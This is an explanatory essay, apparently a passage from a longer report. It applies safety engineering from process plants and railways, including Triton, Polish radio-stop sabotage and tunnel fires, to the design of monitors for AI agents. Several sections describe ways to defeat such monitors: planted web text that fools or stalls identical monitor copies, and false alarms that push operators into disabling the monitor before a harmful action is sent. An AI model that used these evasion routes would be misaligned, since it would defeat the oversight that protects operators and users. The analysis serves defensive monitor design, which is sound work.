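A sensor can fail dangerously without anyone noticing. For example, a pressure transmitter may freeze at a normal reading, and the fault stays hidden until the next test or emergency. Let *λ* be the rate of such hidden failures and *τ* the time between tests. If the sensor was working at the last test, the probability that it has failed a time *t* later is about *λt*. This probability rises from zero to *λτ* over the interval, so its average is *λτ*/2.

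With a failure rate of one in a million per hour and a test every 8,760 hours (one year), *λτ* is 0.00876 and the average probability of failure on demand is about 4.4×10⁻³, or one in 228.

When a plant has several sensors, its designers must decide how many have to agree before it trips. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can cause a trip, so protection is lost only if both fail. The probability that both have failed at time *t* is (*λt*)², which averages (*λτ*)²/3. Squaring the average for one sensor would give (*λτ*)²/4, which is too low because the probability of having failed peaks at the same moment for both sensors, just before their shared test. Vatn shows that testing the second sensor halfway through the first one's interval reduces the (*λτ*)²/3 average by 38% without extra equipment.

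Spurious trips depend on a different failure rate, *λ*ₛ, the rate at which a sensor gives false trip signals. When a trip requires two false signals at once, the average repair time *R* also matters, because the second sensor must fail before the first is repaired. The table combines Vatn's formulas for missed demands with Ye's for spurious trips, leaving out shared causes for now. For spurious trips, it uses *λ*ₛ = 4.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, from Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, and a repair time of 72 hours, which reproduces Kenexis' results.

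| Votes needed to trip | Probability of failure on demand | Worked value | Spurious trip rate | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | *λτ*/2 | 4.4×10⁻³ | *λ*ₛ | 25 years |
| One out of two | (*λτ*)²/3 | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | 2*λ*ₛ | 13 years |
| Two out of two | *λτ* | 8.8×10⁻³ | 2*λ*ₛ²*R* | 39,000 years |
| Two out of three | (*λτ*)² | 7.7×10⁻⁵ | 6*λ*ₛ²*R* | 13,000 years |

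With two sensors, the designer has to choose which failure to reduce. If either sensor can trip the plant, missed demands become about 170 times less likely than with one sensor, but spurious trips become twice as frequent. If both must agree, spurious trips almost disappear, but missed demands become twice as likely. Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces both failures, and Kenexis says this arrangement is popular where a plant needs strong protection but can't tolerate frequent spurious trips. It is also the most complex and expensive of the four arrangements.

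Ye gives a general rule for the trade-off. If *M* of *N* sensors must work for the plant to trip when it should, then *N* − *M* + 1 of them must not give false signals for it to keep running when it should. With a fixed number of sensors, making one requirement easier to meet makes the other harder.

### When one cause disables several sensors

A spurious trip every 13,000 years and the 7.7×10⁻⁵ figure are both hard to believe because they assume that the sensors fail independently. The guidance lists several ways one cause can affect more than one device, including plugged connections, corrosion, software errors, a lost power supply and human mistakes.

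The usual correction is to assume that a share *β* of each sensor's failures has a cause that disables all of them together. The shared part behaves like a single sensor and contributes *βλτ*/2, while the voting formula applies to the rest. For two-out-of-three voting, the probability of failure on demand becomes

*βλτ*/2 + [(1 − *β*)*λτ*]².

With *β* at 10%, the shared part is 4.4×10⁻⁴ and the independent part is 6.2×10⁻⁵. The total is 5.0×10⁻⁴, and shared causes account for almost 90% of it. Three sensors are then about nine times better than one, compared with 57 times under the simple formula. The sensors drop from the range for safety integrity level 4 to the range for level 3. Shared causes would contribute as much as independent ones even if *β* were only about 1.7%.

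The same 10% share affects spurious trips even more. The three sensors would trip the plant about once in 250 years instead of once in 13,000.

The value of *β* also depends on the method used. The method used by Hauge and colleagues, as Vatn summarises it, measures *β* for a pair of sensors and doubles the shared term for two-out-of-three voting, because a cause that disables any two of the three defeats the vote. This would raise the 4.4×10⁻⁴ to 8.8×10⁻⁴.

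Designers try to reduce *β* by using different kinds of devices and physically separating them. But according to the guidance, sensors from different manufacturers may offer little diversity if they connect to the process in the same way.

### What happens when a sensor or its power is lost

Plants also need a default for missing information. In the design that Kenexis calls fail-safe, and engineers call de-energise-to-trip, current flows through the safety circuit in normal operation, and interrupting it trips the plant. A broken wire therefore trips the plant, just as a shutdown command would, so the system fails closed in the sense used for agent monitors.

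An energise-to-trip circuit is unpowered in normal operation and needs power to trip. A broken wire therefore has no visible effect, but it leaves the system unable to trip. This design makes sense where a false trip would do damage, such as flooding an occupied room with fire-suppressing gas. Hauge and colleagues note that a loss of hydraulic supply to a valve counts as a safe fault in a de-energise-to-trip design and a dangerous one in an energise-to-trip design.

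The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2003) permits systems that don't go to a safe state when they lose power, but only if they can detect a broken circuit, detect a loss of power and have a backup supply. An agent monitor that fails open without alerting anyone would not meet the equivalent conditions.

The designer must also choose how the logic solver treats the loss of one sensor out of three. If it counts the missing reading as a vote to trip, either remaining sensor can shut down the plant (one-out-of-two). If it counts the missing reading as a vote to continue, both remaining sensors must vote to trip (two-out-of-two).

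If the plant ran like this for a whole test interval, the probability of failure on demand would be 2.6×10⁻⁵ under the first policy and 8.8×10⁻³ under the second, more than 300 times as high. With a 10% common-cause share, the ratio falls to about 18. Either way, the plant keeps running with some protection, which a single sensor can't offer.

The 2003 standard limits how long this can last. If the system can tolerate a fault, the plant may run while technicians repair it, but only for the repair time that the designers assumed in their reliability calculation. After that, the plant must go to a safe state or take another action the designers specified to reach one. If there is no spare and the protection acts only on occasional demands, the plant may run during the repair only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the intact system did. If the protection operates continuously,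 the plant must reach or stay in a safe state, and detecting the fault and acting on it must together take less time than the accident would take to occur. The IEC has since replaced this edition, and separate rules cover deliberate bypasses during maintenance.

Under the middle rule, a purchasing agent could keep running without its monitor if, for instance, the firm's bank blocked payments to new recipients in the meantime and this gave equal protection. A single fail-open or fail-closed switch can't implement this rule, because the default would depend on what other protection was in place.

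### What changes when the faults are deliberate

Plant engineers estimate the accident rate by multiplying how often dangerous events occur by the probability that the protection fails. If pressure in a pipeline exceeds its safe limit once in ten years, sensors with a failure probability of 5.0×10⁻⁴ would miss such an event about once in 20,000 years. The multiplication works because a failed sensor doesn't make a pressure surge more likely. But an attacker can disable the protection and then cause the dangerous event, or do both with one web page. The failure and the event then happen together, so the product understates the risk.

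Vatn explains that engineers use a different measure for systems that face frequent demands, because a demand will probably arrive before anyone deals with the fault. An attacker who can stall a monitor and then immediately supply a harmful action puts an agent in much the same position, even if harmful actions are rare in ordinary use.

Shortening the test interval also doesn't reduce the risk from a weakness that the tests can't detect. In the formula *λτ*/2, testing twice as often halves the risk because each test finds faults that have developed since the last one. But a monitor that a certain phrase can fool has had that weakness since it was installed, and a daily test that doesn't include the phrase will never find it. Hauge and colleagues describe similar failures in plants, such as a software error that tests never reveal and that appears only in a real emergency. They account for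 such failures with a separate term that doesn't shrink with more frequent testing.

Hauge and colleagues also distinguish between random and systematic failures. Random failures come from natural component wear, and they treat these as independent. Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design, installation or operation, and can affect several components at once. Under the basic standard behind IEC 61511, engineers need to calculate only the random part, although its method for common causes also covers some systematic failures. Hauge and colleagues include both because systematic failures can dominate. Planted text belongs with the systematic failures because it exploits how the monitor was built.

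Suppose an operator runs three copies of the same monitor and blocks an action only if at least two object. All three read the same page, so a text that fools one will usually fool the others. In the plant's terms, *β* is 100%, and the formula for three sensors gives 4.4×10⁻³, the same as for one. Even that figure is too optimistic for the copies, because it is based on random wear and doesn't measure how often an attacker succeeds. A text that stalls one copy will also tend to stall the others, and voting can't produce a verdict if none of the copies returns one.

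Copies are still useful against ordinary faults. If one server crashes, the other two can answer, and the plant formulas describe this case reasonably well. Copies of a language model can also give different answers to a borderline case because their output is partly random, and voting reduces that variation. The doctored photographs rarely fooled a second guard, which suggests that monitors built on different models might share fewer weaknesses.

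Process plants also have something similar to forced trips. Lundteigen and Rausand include false demands as well as faulty equipment when they calculate the spurious trip rate. Examples are sunlight that sets off a flame detector, or a real flame from welding. Requiring two detectors to agree doesn't help much, because the same sunlight may reach every detector facing the same window. A product review that someone deliberately fills with suspicious phrases to trigger an agent monitor is also a false demand.

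Voting helps more against an attacker who has to break into each channel separately. With two-out-of-three voting, the attacker needs two channels to force a trip and two to prevent one. A single channel is enough to force a trip with one-out-of-two voting, or to prevent one with two-out-of-two. If the attacker can only crash channels, crashing two in a two-out-of-three system shuts down the plant when missing readings count as votes to trip, and disables its protection when they count as votes to continue.

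### Triton, an attack on the safety system itself

In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical company in Saudi Arabia. Their software, Triton, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which serve as logic solvers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study based on public reports, the attackers entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall by May. They then used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation.

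An attacker who controls a safety controller can trip the plant at will or, more dangerously, stop it from tripping when it should. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the Triton malware was meant to keep a refinery's safety systems from working while everything looked normal, so that the attackers could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Triton instead caused a fault, and the safety systems shut down the refinery twice. The charges are unproven, but an analysis from SANS, a security-training organisation, reached a similar conclusion about the aim, because someone who only wanted to stop production could have done so more easily through the ordinary control system. SANS suspected that Triton was meant to be paired with a second attack that would drive the process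 into danger once the protection was gone.

The first shutdown came in early June, when the malware accidentally tripped one controller and halted the refinery. Engineers attributed it to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after a week. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the attack, later said at a conference that the June investigation was inadequate and gave the attackers two more months in the network, during which they ran their programs several times (Dark Reading, *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, 2019).

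Schneider Electric disputed parts of this. It said the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to its laboratory, and that disconnecting them from power had cleared their memory. The laboratory could still test the hardware, which worked, but the evidence of an attack was gone.

Six controllers tripped on 4 August, according to Idaho National Laboratory, or 7 August, according to Dark Reading. Investigators found that the controllers had begun a safe shutdown after a check comparing the program code in their redundant processors failed. This time the plant suspected an attack, and the investigation uncovered the malware. The refinery was down for another ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue. Gutmanis said the worst case could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide gas, and that the company "got lucky".

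The redundant processors helped here because somebody had tampered with their code and the copies no longer matched. The same comparison could reveal tampering with an AI monitor's software. It wouldn't reveal a poisoned web page, since identical monitors that read the same page can all make the same mistake.

Triton also gives some support for failing closed after an unexplained internal fault. If the controllers had kept the plant running despite the mismatch, the attackers might have had time to correct their mistake. But this evidence is limited, because the attackers' own error caused the trips. Better malware might have passed the check and left the refinery running without protection. And if the attackers had only wanted to stop production, the same default would have given them two shutdowns.

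A more practical lesson for agents from the June restart is that an operator who assumes a trip was an ordinary malfunction may destroy the evidence that it wasn't. Restarting a blocked agent with a clean history gets it working again, but can also erase the record of the planted text that caused the block, while the page containing that text stays online for the next agent to read.

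## Why do railways stop trains by default, and how has that been abused?

A railway signal turns red when there is a train ahead, but also when a wire breaks or the power fails. Trains therefore sometimes stop unnecessarily. Railways accept this because a stopped train is usually safe and staff have a routine for restarting it. But because trains are easy to stop, saboteurs have been able to halt them with about $30 worth of radio equipment. A rule requiring drivers to stop wherever they were also contributed to 30 deaths in a tunnel fire.

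### One red signal for every fault

Signalling engineers divide a line into sections called blocks and normally allow only one train into each at a time. Many railways detect trains with a track circuit. A power supply at one end of the block sends a weak current along the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other end. The current holds the relay in the "clear" position. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current flows through them instead of the relay. The relay then leaves the "clear" position, which turns the signal guarding the block red.

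The relay also drops if a rail breaks, a wire comes loose or the power supply fails. The track circuit can't distinguish these faults from a train, so the signal turns red for all of them. A red signal is the right response to a broken rail and a tolerable one to a failed power supply.

William Robinson, an American engineer, arrived at this design in 1872 after trying the reverse. In his 1870 system, an empty block left the signal without power, so a broken wire could make an occupied block look empty. His later design works like the de-energise-to-trip circuits in process plants.

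Railway engineers use "right-side failure" for a fault that stops trains and "wrong-side failure" for one that creates danger. In a track circuit, a right-side failure causes a spurious trip, while a wrong-side failure can cause a missed demand. Track circuits are designed so that most faults are right-side failures, but some are not. Rust, sand or fallen leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, so that current keeps flowing to the relay as if the track were empty. At Cowan in Australia, sand on the rails kept the track circuit from detecting a train, and another train ran into it from behind. In another case, a relay stuck at "clear" because its plastic case had warped in the heat and was holding up the contacts.

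Railways need other measures against these failures. They may lower speeds where leaves fall on the line, and British level crossings use a mechanical switch, pressed down by the wheels, in addition to the track circuit. The switch doesn't share the track circuit's weakness, just as an industrial plant's second sensor of a different make and type doesn't share the first sensor's.

Saboteurs can make signals stop trains needlessly or fail to stop them when there is danger. A wire tied across the two rails has the same electrical effect as a train, so it stops traffic. In 1995, near Palo Verde in Arizona, saboteurs moved sections of rail out of place but kept them electrically connected. The current kept flowing, so the driver got no stop signal and the train derailed. Stopping trains is much easier, and British trains carry a tool that can do it. This is a length of wire with a clip at each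 end, which the crew can use to turn the signals red after an accident. A circuit that didn't respond to a saboteur's wire would probably not respond to the crew's either.

The break-even formula for a monitor that has timed out, *q* = *B* / (*B* + *L*), helps explain why railways put up with this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless stop costs $5,000 and a collision costs $50 million. Stopping is then cheaper whenever the chance of danger behind a failed signal is above about one in 10,000. Saboteurs lower that chance by causing extra false alarms, but they would have to cause a great many before running past red signals became the better policy.

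### Getting a stopped train moving again

A railway would be unusable if every failed relay closed the line until a technician arrived. Drivers normally treat a failed signal as red, stop, and contact the signaller, who controls traffic in the area. The signaller may then authorise the driver to pass the signal slowly enough to stop before any obstruction the driver can see.

US regulations call this restricted speed. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Restricted Speed Enforcement for Positive Train Control Systems*, a train at restricted speed must be able to stop within half the range of vision and may not exceed 20 mph. If *v* is the train's speed, *t* the driver's reaction time, *a* the rate at which the brakes slow the train and *S* the distance the driver can see, then

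*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *S*/2.

Suppose the driver reacts in three seconds and the brakes slow the train by 0.5 metres per second every second. In fog that limits the view to 100 metres, the train may go no faster than about 13 mph. Once the driver can see a little more than 210 metres, the 20 mph limit applies instead. Because each train must be able to stop within half the distance its driver can see, two trains approaching each other can both stop before they meet.

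When a track circuit fails, the driver watches the track ahead and goes slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. The driver can't restart just because they think the signal is broken. The signaller, who can check where other trains are, has to agree.

Positive train control (PTC), a more recent system that brakes a train automatically if the driver doesn't, takes the same approach. The Federal Railroad Administration (2022) explains that PTC has to prevent, among other things, unauthorised entry into work zones and derailments caused by excessive speed. On lines with signals, it must also enforce restricted speed when a main-line switch ahead is in the wrong position or its position is unknown. A missing reading therefore has the same effect as a dangerous one, which is to slow the train rather than halt it.

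PTC itself can fail during a journey. The rule in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, lets the train continue at a speed that depends on its cargo and on what other protection the line has:

| Protection that remains | Train | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| No block signals | Carrying materials that are poisonous to inhale | 30 mph |
| No block signals | Any other | 40 mph |
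| Block signals | Freight carrying such materials | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Other freight | 49 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Signals in the cab with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |

On lines where PTC is the only way to send the crew their movement instructions, the train may not exceed restricted speed until staff have reserved the track ahead for it. In every case, somebody has to report the failure to a designated railroad officer as soon as it is safe and practicable. A train with defective onboard equipment may go only as far as the next place designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment.

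An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Restrictions imposed when device fails and/or is cut*, covers simpler train-stop devices. It lets a train whose device has failed continue to the next point where the crew can report the fault. The train may travel at up to 40 mph on a line with block signals but only at restricted speed on a line without them.

These rules are cruder than the process-industry rule for running during a repair, because nobody calculates the risk for a particular train, but a crew can apply them from a short list. They would also limit the damage from a deliberate attack. If someone disabled PTC on a passenger train on a line with block signals, the train would have to slow to 59 mph, and the attacker would still have to defeat the signals or mislead the driver to cause a collision.

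Restarting is also dangerous, because staff may mistake a real alarm for a false one. *Two trains crash in Japan, killing more than 40* (2009) describes a crash near Shigaraki in 1991. Workers couldn't get a green signal for a crowded train to leave the station. The system indicated that another train was approaching on the single track, but they thought this was a mistake, overrode the system and sent the train out 11 minutes late. The two trains collided head-on, and 42 people died. The crash shows that staff need better evidence than their own belief that the equipment is faulty before they restart a train.

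### Three tones that stop a Polish train

Poland's older railway radios respond to an emergency command called radio-stop, a sequence of three tones that makes any locomotive receiving it stop. The system has no encryption or authentication, so the receiver doesn't check who sent the command. Lukasz Olejnik, quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (2023), said that the frequencies and tones are known. Polish radio and train enthusiasts had discussed the command online for years. Olejnik put the cost of the equipment at as little as $30, according to Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways*.

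In August 2023, somebody used the command to stop more than 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, which cites a Polish news outlet, says the trains stopped at about 23:30 and traffic resumed at around 02:00. It dates the attack to the early hours of Saturday 26 August, so the 23:30 stop was probably on Friday evening. Other accounts put the first signal at 21:23. Either way, the disruption lasted less than five hours. If 20 trains each waited two and a half hours, a $30 transmitter caused 50 hours of delay in total.

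Trains stopped again on the line between Warsaw and Białystok on Sunday. That day, police in Białystok arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer, over unauthorised use of the signal. False signals still stopped 25 trains in four regions on Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim to Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) reports that the attackers also broadcast the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin. A Polish official quoted by Security Affairs linked the attacks to Russian attempts to destabilise the country. But the attack was so easy that different people could have caused different incidents.

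Polish rail authorities said the Szczecin attack posed no major safety risk. The tones could stop a train but couldn't turn a red signal green, so the attackers had no direct way to send one train into another. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) took a more serious view of a later case. It says in *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* that a 57-year-old man used radio-stop for more than a year to halt trains on bridges in Wrocław, creating a risk of a large-scale disaster. ABW doesn't explain how such a disaster would have happened, but passengers have few ways off a train on a bridge, and the attacker could choose where to send the signal.

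### Authentication and a new single point of failure

Poland planned to deal with false stop signals by replacing its old radios with GSM-R, a digital railway system with encryption and authentication. Ingram, quoting *Wired*, says that in 2023 the transport agency intended to use GSM-R almost everywhere by 2025. The rollout has been slower than that. PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), a statement from the company that manages the network, says the system fully entered service on the first stretches of line, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, on 14 December 2025. A larger group of lines was due to follow on 8 March 2026, bringing the total to about 1,500 km.

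That is less than a tenth of the roughly 19,000 km of line the company manages. The company says GSM-R greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised stop signals, which it calls one of the main shortcomings of the old radio. Developing Telecoms reports that workers had begun putting up the last mast on the Central Railway Line, one of the country's most important routes, and that testing was planned for August 2026. Trains on lines without GSM-R still depend on the old radio.

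Authentication doesn't help when the radio stops working. On the evening of 23 June 2026, a fault in Germany's GSM-R radio system halted every train in the country for about two hours. The network operator's infrastructure chief said the cause appeared to be the scheduled replacement of a component (ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains* (2026)). The operator held the trains at stations, where it is much better to wait than on a bridge (Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026)).

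A routine part swap stopped far more trains than the Polish saboteurs did. Drivers also use the radio to reach signallers, so a radio failure can both stop trains and remove the usual way of restarting them. An agent system has the same weakness if one server both runs the monitor and carries requests for human approval.

### Braking commands on American freight trains

In the United States, a device at the rear of many freight trains exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes on command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that an attacker with a software-defined radio can create messages that the device accepts. These messages could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

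The messages do contain a checksum, a short code that the sender calculates from the rest of the message. If interference changes part of the message, the code will usually no longer match, so the receiver can detect most random errors. But calculating the checksum requires no secret, so an attacker can produce a correct one for a forged message.

CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when it updated the advisory in September 2025. It also says nobody can exploit the flaw remotely, and it rated the severity on the assumption that an attacker would be near the equipment. The flaw is still more serious than the Polish one, because a forged command could halt a train in both cases, but here it might also make the brakes fail.

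CISA says the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, is pursuing new devices and protocols to replace the current ones. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says it can't offer a specific countermeasure because the weakness lies in the shared protocol, and that no software fix is planned. Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, a news summary, gives 2027 as the target for the replacement and says a researcher first reported the flaw in 2012. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* says the industry had known for 20 years. Even counting from 2012, railroads will have run with the flaw for about 15 years by the 2027 target.

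Authentication also has limits when anyone nearby must be able to use a stop control. In February 2026, a man pulled the emergency brakes on a train taking oil to Ukraine. Rzeczpospolita's *Mołdawianin, który zatrzymał pociąg z ropą dla Ukrainy, nie stanie przed sądem* (2026) reports that psychiatrists found him insane at the time, and that Poland's internal security agency, ABW, is still investigating whether somebody gave him the idea.

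### When a train should keep going

Two fires in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel show how much the safe state can depend on where a train is. The tunnel is nearly 14 km long, and in 1969 the railway's manual required crews to stop at once if they found a fire. Hisamune and Nakayama (2015), in *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire*, reconstruct what happened from newspapers and other published accounts.

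In December 1969, the crew of the sleeper train Nihonkai discovered a fire in the generator car. The driver thought that stopping in the tunnel would make it harder to evacuate passengers and fight the fire, so he kept going. Other crew members moved passengers away from the burning car. The train stopped 300 metres outside the tunnel, about seven minutes after the crew discovered the fire, and firefighters put it out. None of the 500 or so people aboard was hurt. The national railway then disciplined the driver for breaking the rule.

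In November 1972, a dining car on the express Kitaguni caught fire in the same tunnel, with about 760 people aboard. This driver followed the manual and stopped, 5.3 km from the entrance. The crew couldn't put out the fire, so they uncoupled the cars behind it and tried to separate those in front. When they couldn't, they decided to drive the front of the train out, but the power failed 39 minutes after the stop. The driver asked the control centre to restore it, but the controllers refused because they feared electrocutions and other harm. Thirty people died of carbon monoxide poisoning and 714 were injured.

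Hisamune and Nakayama estimate that the train could have left the tunnel in five to ten minutes if it had kept going. At normal speed it would have needed roughly six, since it had about 8.6 km left and trains usually passed through the whole tunnel in about ten minutes. The power lasted much longer than that, but nobody can be sure that the burning train would have kept running.

Besides the stopping rule, Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* blames flammable materials in the cars, poor ventilation and radios that didn't work underground. Hisamune and Nakayama think that punishing the first driver for breaking the rule helped persuade the second to obey it. This is hard to prove from only two fires, but it is plausible. After the second fire, the railway withdrew the punishment and rewrote the manual to require crews to get the train out of the tunnel before stopping if it could still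 move.

On some passenger trains, pulling the emergency handle alerts the driver, who can delay braking until the train has left a tunnel or bridge. A passenger can therefore report a fire that the driver can't see, and the driver, who knows where the train is, can choose where to stop. A prankster can also do less damage than with a handle that always stops the train.

A railway that tells drivers to keep going still needs a plan for trains that stop anyway. In 1996, a train carrying trucks caught fire as it entered the Channel Tunnel between France and England. The policy was to drive through to the far side, but a second warning suggested a serious problem with the train, and the driver stopped 19 km into the tunnel. The locomotive then lost power. The fire did about £200 million of damage, but all 34 people aboard escaped with only minor injuries. Within about half an hour, they had reached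 a separate service tunnel, which the builders had provided as a refuge for people whose train couldn't get out.

In 2011, a train stopped in a 685-metre tunnel in Hokkaido, Japan. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* (2011) explains that the company's manual required trains to leave tunnels in an emergency, but also required staff to see a fire before evacuating anyone. Thick smoke hid the flames. The control centre told the conductor to wait, and about half an hour after the stop, passengers began to leave on their own. The company confirmed the fire more than two hours after the stop. Forty of the 240 passengers went to hospital, none with life-threatening injuries. Requiring staff to see a fire probably prevented some needless evacuations, but in this case the smoke made that impossible. An agent operator would make the same mistake by requiring an explanation from the monitor for each alarm before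 anyone acts on it, because an attacker can delay the explanation.

### What carries over to agents

Railways restart a stopped train with help from someone who has a separate source of information. A person reviewing a blocked agent also needs one, such as the payment system's own records. A reviewer who sees only the page that caused the block can do little more than guess whether the alarm was false, as the workers at Shigaraki did. The reviewer could also let the agent continue in a degraded mode until someone finds the cause, as a signaller lets a train continue slowly.

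Authentication would only partly protect AI agents from this kind of abuse. An operator should authenticate the command that stops all of its agents, or a stranger may learn to send it. Anthropic's published test string was a little like radio-stop, because anybody could send it. But most attacks that trip a monitor are more like the wire across the rails, because they give the monitor a false reason to stop the agent without forging a command. A signature can prove that a shop published a review, but that doesn't help if the shop is the attacker.

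As Hokuriku shows, a stop rule should account for where the agent is in its task. Blocking an agent halfway through moving a customer database, rather than before it starts, is like stopping a train in a tunnel rather than at a station. A monitor that judges each action separately can't distinguish the two cases unless someone specifies which steps belong together.

Railways also have advantages that agents lack. A stopped train still occupies its block, so the track circuit keeps the signal behind it red and following trains stop too. But when a monitor halts an agent halfway through a task, other programs may keep changing the same data. A train can also move only along its track, and a driver who can see 200 metres ahead knows roughly what speed is safe. An agent has no comparable way to judge how far ahead its next action might cause harm.

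Attackers also have to get near a train. In Poland, that limited how many trains one transmitter could stop and narrowed the area police had to search, although it still took them from March 2024 to April 2025 to catch the man who was stopping trains on Wrocław's bridges. Someone who plants text on a popular web page can stop agents all over the world without being present.

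## Who may bypass a protective system, and for how long?

People tend to switch off a protective system that keeps tripping for no reason. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll-software company, adopted Claude Code's automatic monitor because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. An attacker could exploit this tendency by making the monitor trip on harmless work until the operator turned it off, and then sending the harmful action. Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence on agents, but industrial plants have long had rules for switching off protective systems.

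HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for inspectors of British offshore oil and gas installations, cites a rough industry benchmark for how many alarms a control room operator can handle. An average of one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, one every two minutes is probably too demanding, and more than one a minute is probably unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, an operator can manage up to ten alarms but will struggle with 20 to 100. If a planted review sets off alarms on 100 purchasing agents within ten minutes, the person reviewing those alarms would be at the top of that range.

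The guide's warning signs for inspectors also include overloaded operators who keep resetting alarms without looking into them, or who "shelve" alarms (silence them temporarily) with no time limit. The guide's example of a limit is 15 minutes, after which the alarm becomes active again.

### What a plant must do first

Plants sometimes need bypasses because technicians have to test and repair sensors while the process runs, and because some trips would prevent a plant from starting up at all. The process-industry standard, IEC 61511, therefore allows bypasses under certain conditions. Elliott quotes the relevant clauses of its second edition in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper from the controller manufacturer Schneider Electric. A plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce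 the risk enough. Operators also need written instructions that cover what to do before and during the bypass, how to remove it, and the maximum time it may last.

The plant must protect bypass switches against unauthorised use, for example with keys or passwords. A note in the standard adds that designers can consider enforcing time limits and capping the number of bypasses active at once.

The 2003 edition, reprinted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), also requires an alarm or a procedure to alert operators when a bypass is active. A bypass should leave other alarms and the manual shutdown controls working. The accompanying guidance, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), suggests keeping bypass alarms separate from the ordinary control system. Before a newly tested safety system goes into service, staff must return every bypass to its normal position.

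HSE's inspectors look for a written policy on who may approve an override (a bypass). Overriding safety-critical instruments should need approval from a higher level than overriding others, and keeping an override in place for longer should need further assessment and approval. The incoming shift must learn which overrides are active, and staff both on the installation and onshore should audit them. Inspectors count it as a finding if someone has left a key in an unused override panel, or if a technician has applied an override at a remote panel without telling the control room.

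The guide also distinguishes overrides by what they disable. An input override makes the system ignore one sensor. An output override acts on the shutdown logic or the valve, and needs special attention because several sensors may rely on the same valve. Several overrides on one system need a combined risk assessment, since each can look harmless alone.

### Where the time limit comes from

The time limit on a bypass, like the limit on running with a faulty sensor, comes from the repair time assumed in the plant's reliability calculation, usually 72 hours. Ed Marszal of Kenexis, a long-standing contributor to one of the standard's committees, says this number was based on staffing, so that a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon can wait for Monday's day shift.

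A single sensor with the failure rate used earlier has an average probability of failure on demand of 4.4×10⁻³, or one in 228. Suppose the plant bypasses it once a year for *b* hours, with nothing in its place. The protection is then certain to fail for a fraction *b*/8,760 of the year, so the average becomes roughly

*λτ*/2 + *b*/8,760.

With *b* at 72 hours, the second term is 8.2×10⁻³, almost twice the first, so 72 hours without protection adds more risk than a year of hidden sensor faults. The total is one in 79, which moves the protection from safety integrity level 2 down to level 1.

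Compensating measures reduce the second term. The best one, according to Marszal, is another device that does the same job and isn't in bypass. If there isn't one, a person generally has to stand in for the bypassed device. That person needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do, and have enough time to do it. If the person fails to act one time in ten, the second term falls to 8.2×10⁻⁴ and the total to about one in 190, which is back within level 2. The alarm guidance that HSE cites doesn't assume a failure rate below one in ten for a person responding to an ordinary alarm.

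Marszal also asks what happens if time runs out before the work is finished, which the clause on time limits doesn't cover. Nuclear regulators have a firmer answer.

### The nuclear version

In the United States, each reactor's operating licence comes with technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working. If some of it isn't, the operator must take the action listed in the specifications or shut the reactor down.

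Many reactors have four channels for each important measurement and shut down when any two signal for it. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse designs, staff typically have 72 hours to repair a failed channel or set it to "trip", so that it counts as a permanent vote to shut down, though individual licences can differ. If they miss the deadline, they have six more hours to take the reactor out of power operation. They may bypass the failed channel, typically for up to 12 hours, while they test the others.

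As in a process plant, if a failed channel counts as a vote to trip, one more false signal is enough to cause a shutdown. At the false-signal rate used for the plant sensors, the chance of a needless shutdown over three days would be about one in 1,000. That is a small drawback when faults are random, but a larger one if somebody can tamper with a channel.

The most useful part of this arrangement for agents is that the regulator decided in advance what happens at the deadline, so the people who want to keep operating don't have to decide under pressure.

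### Three bypasses that preceded accidents

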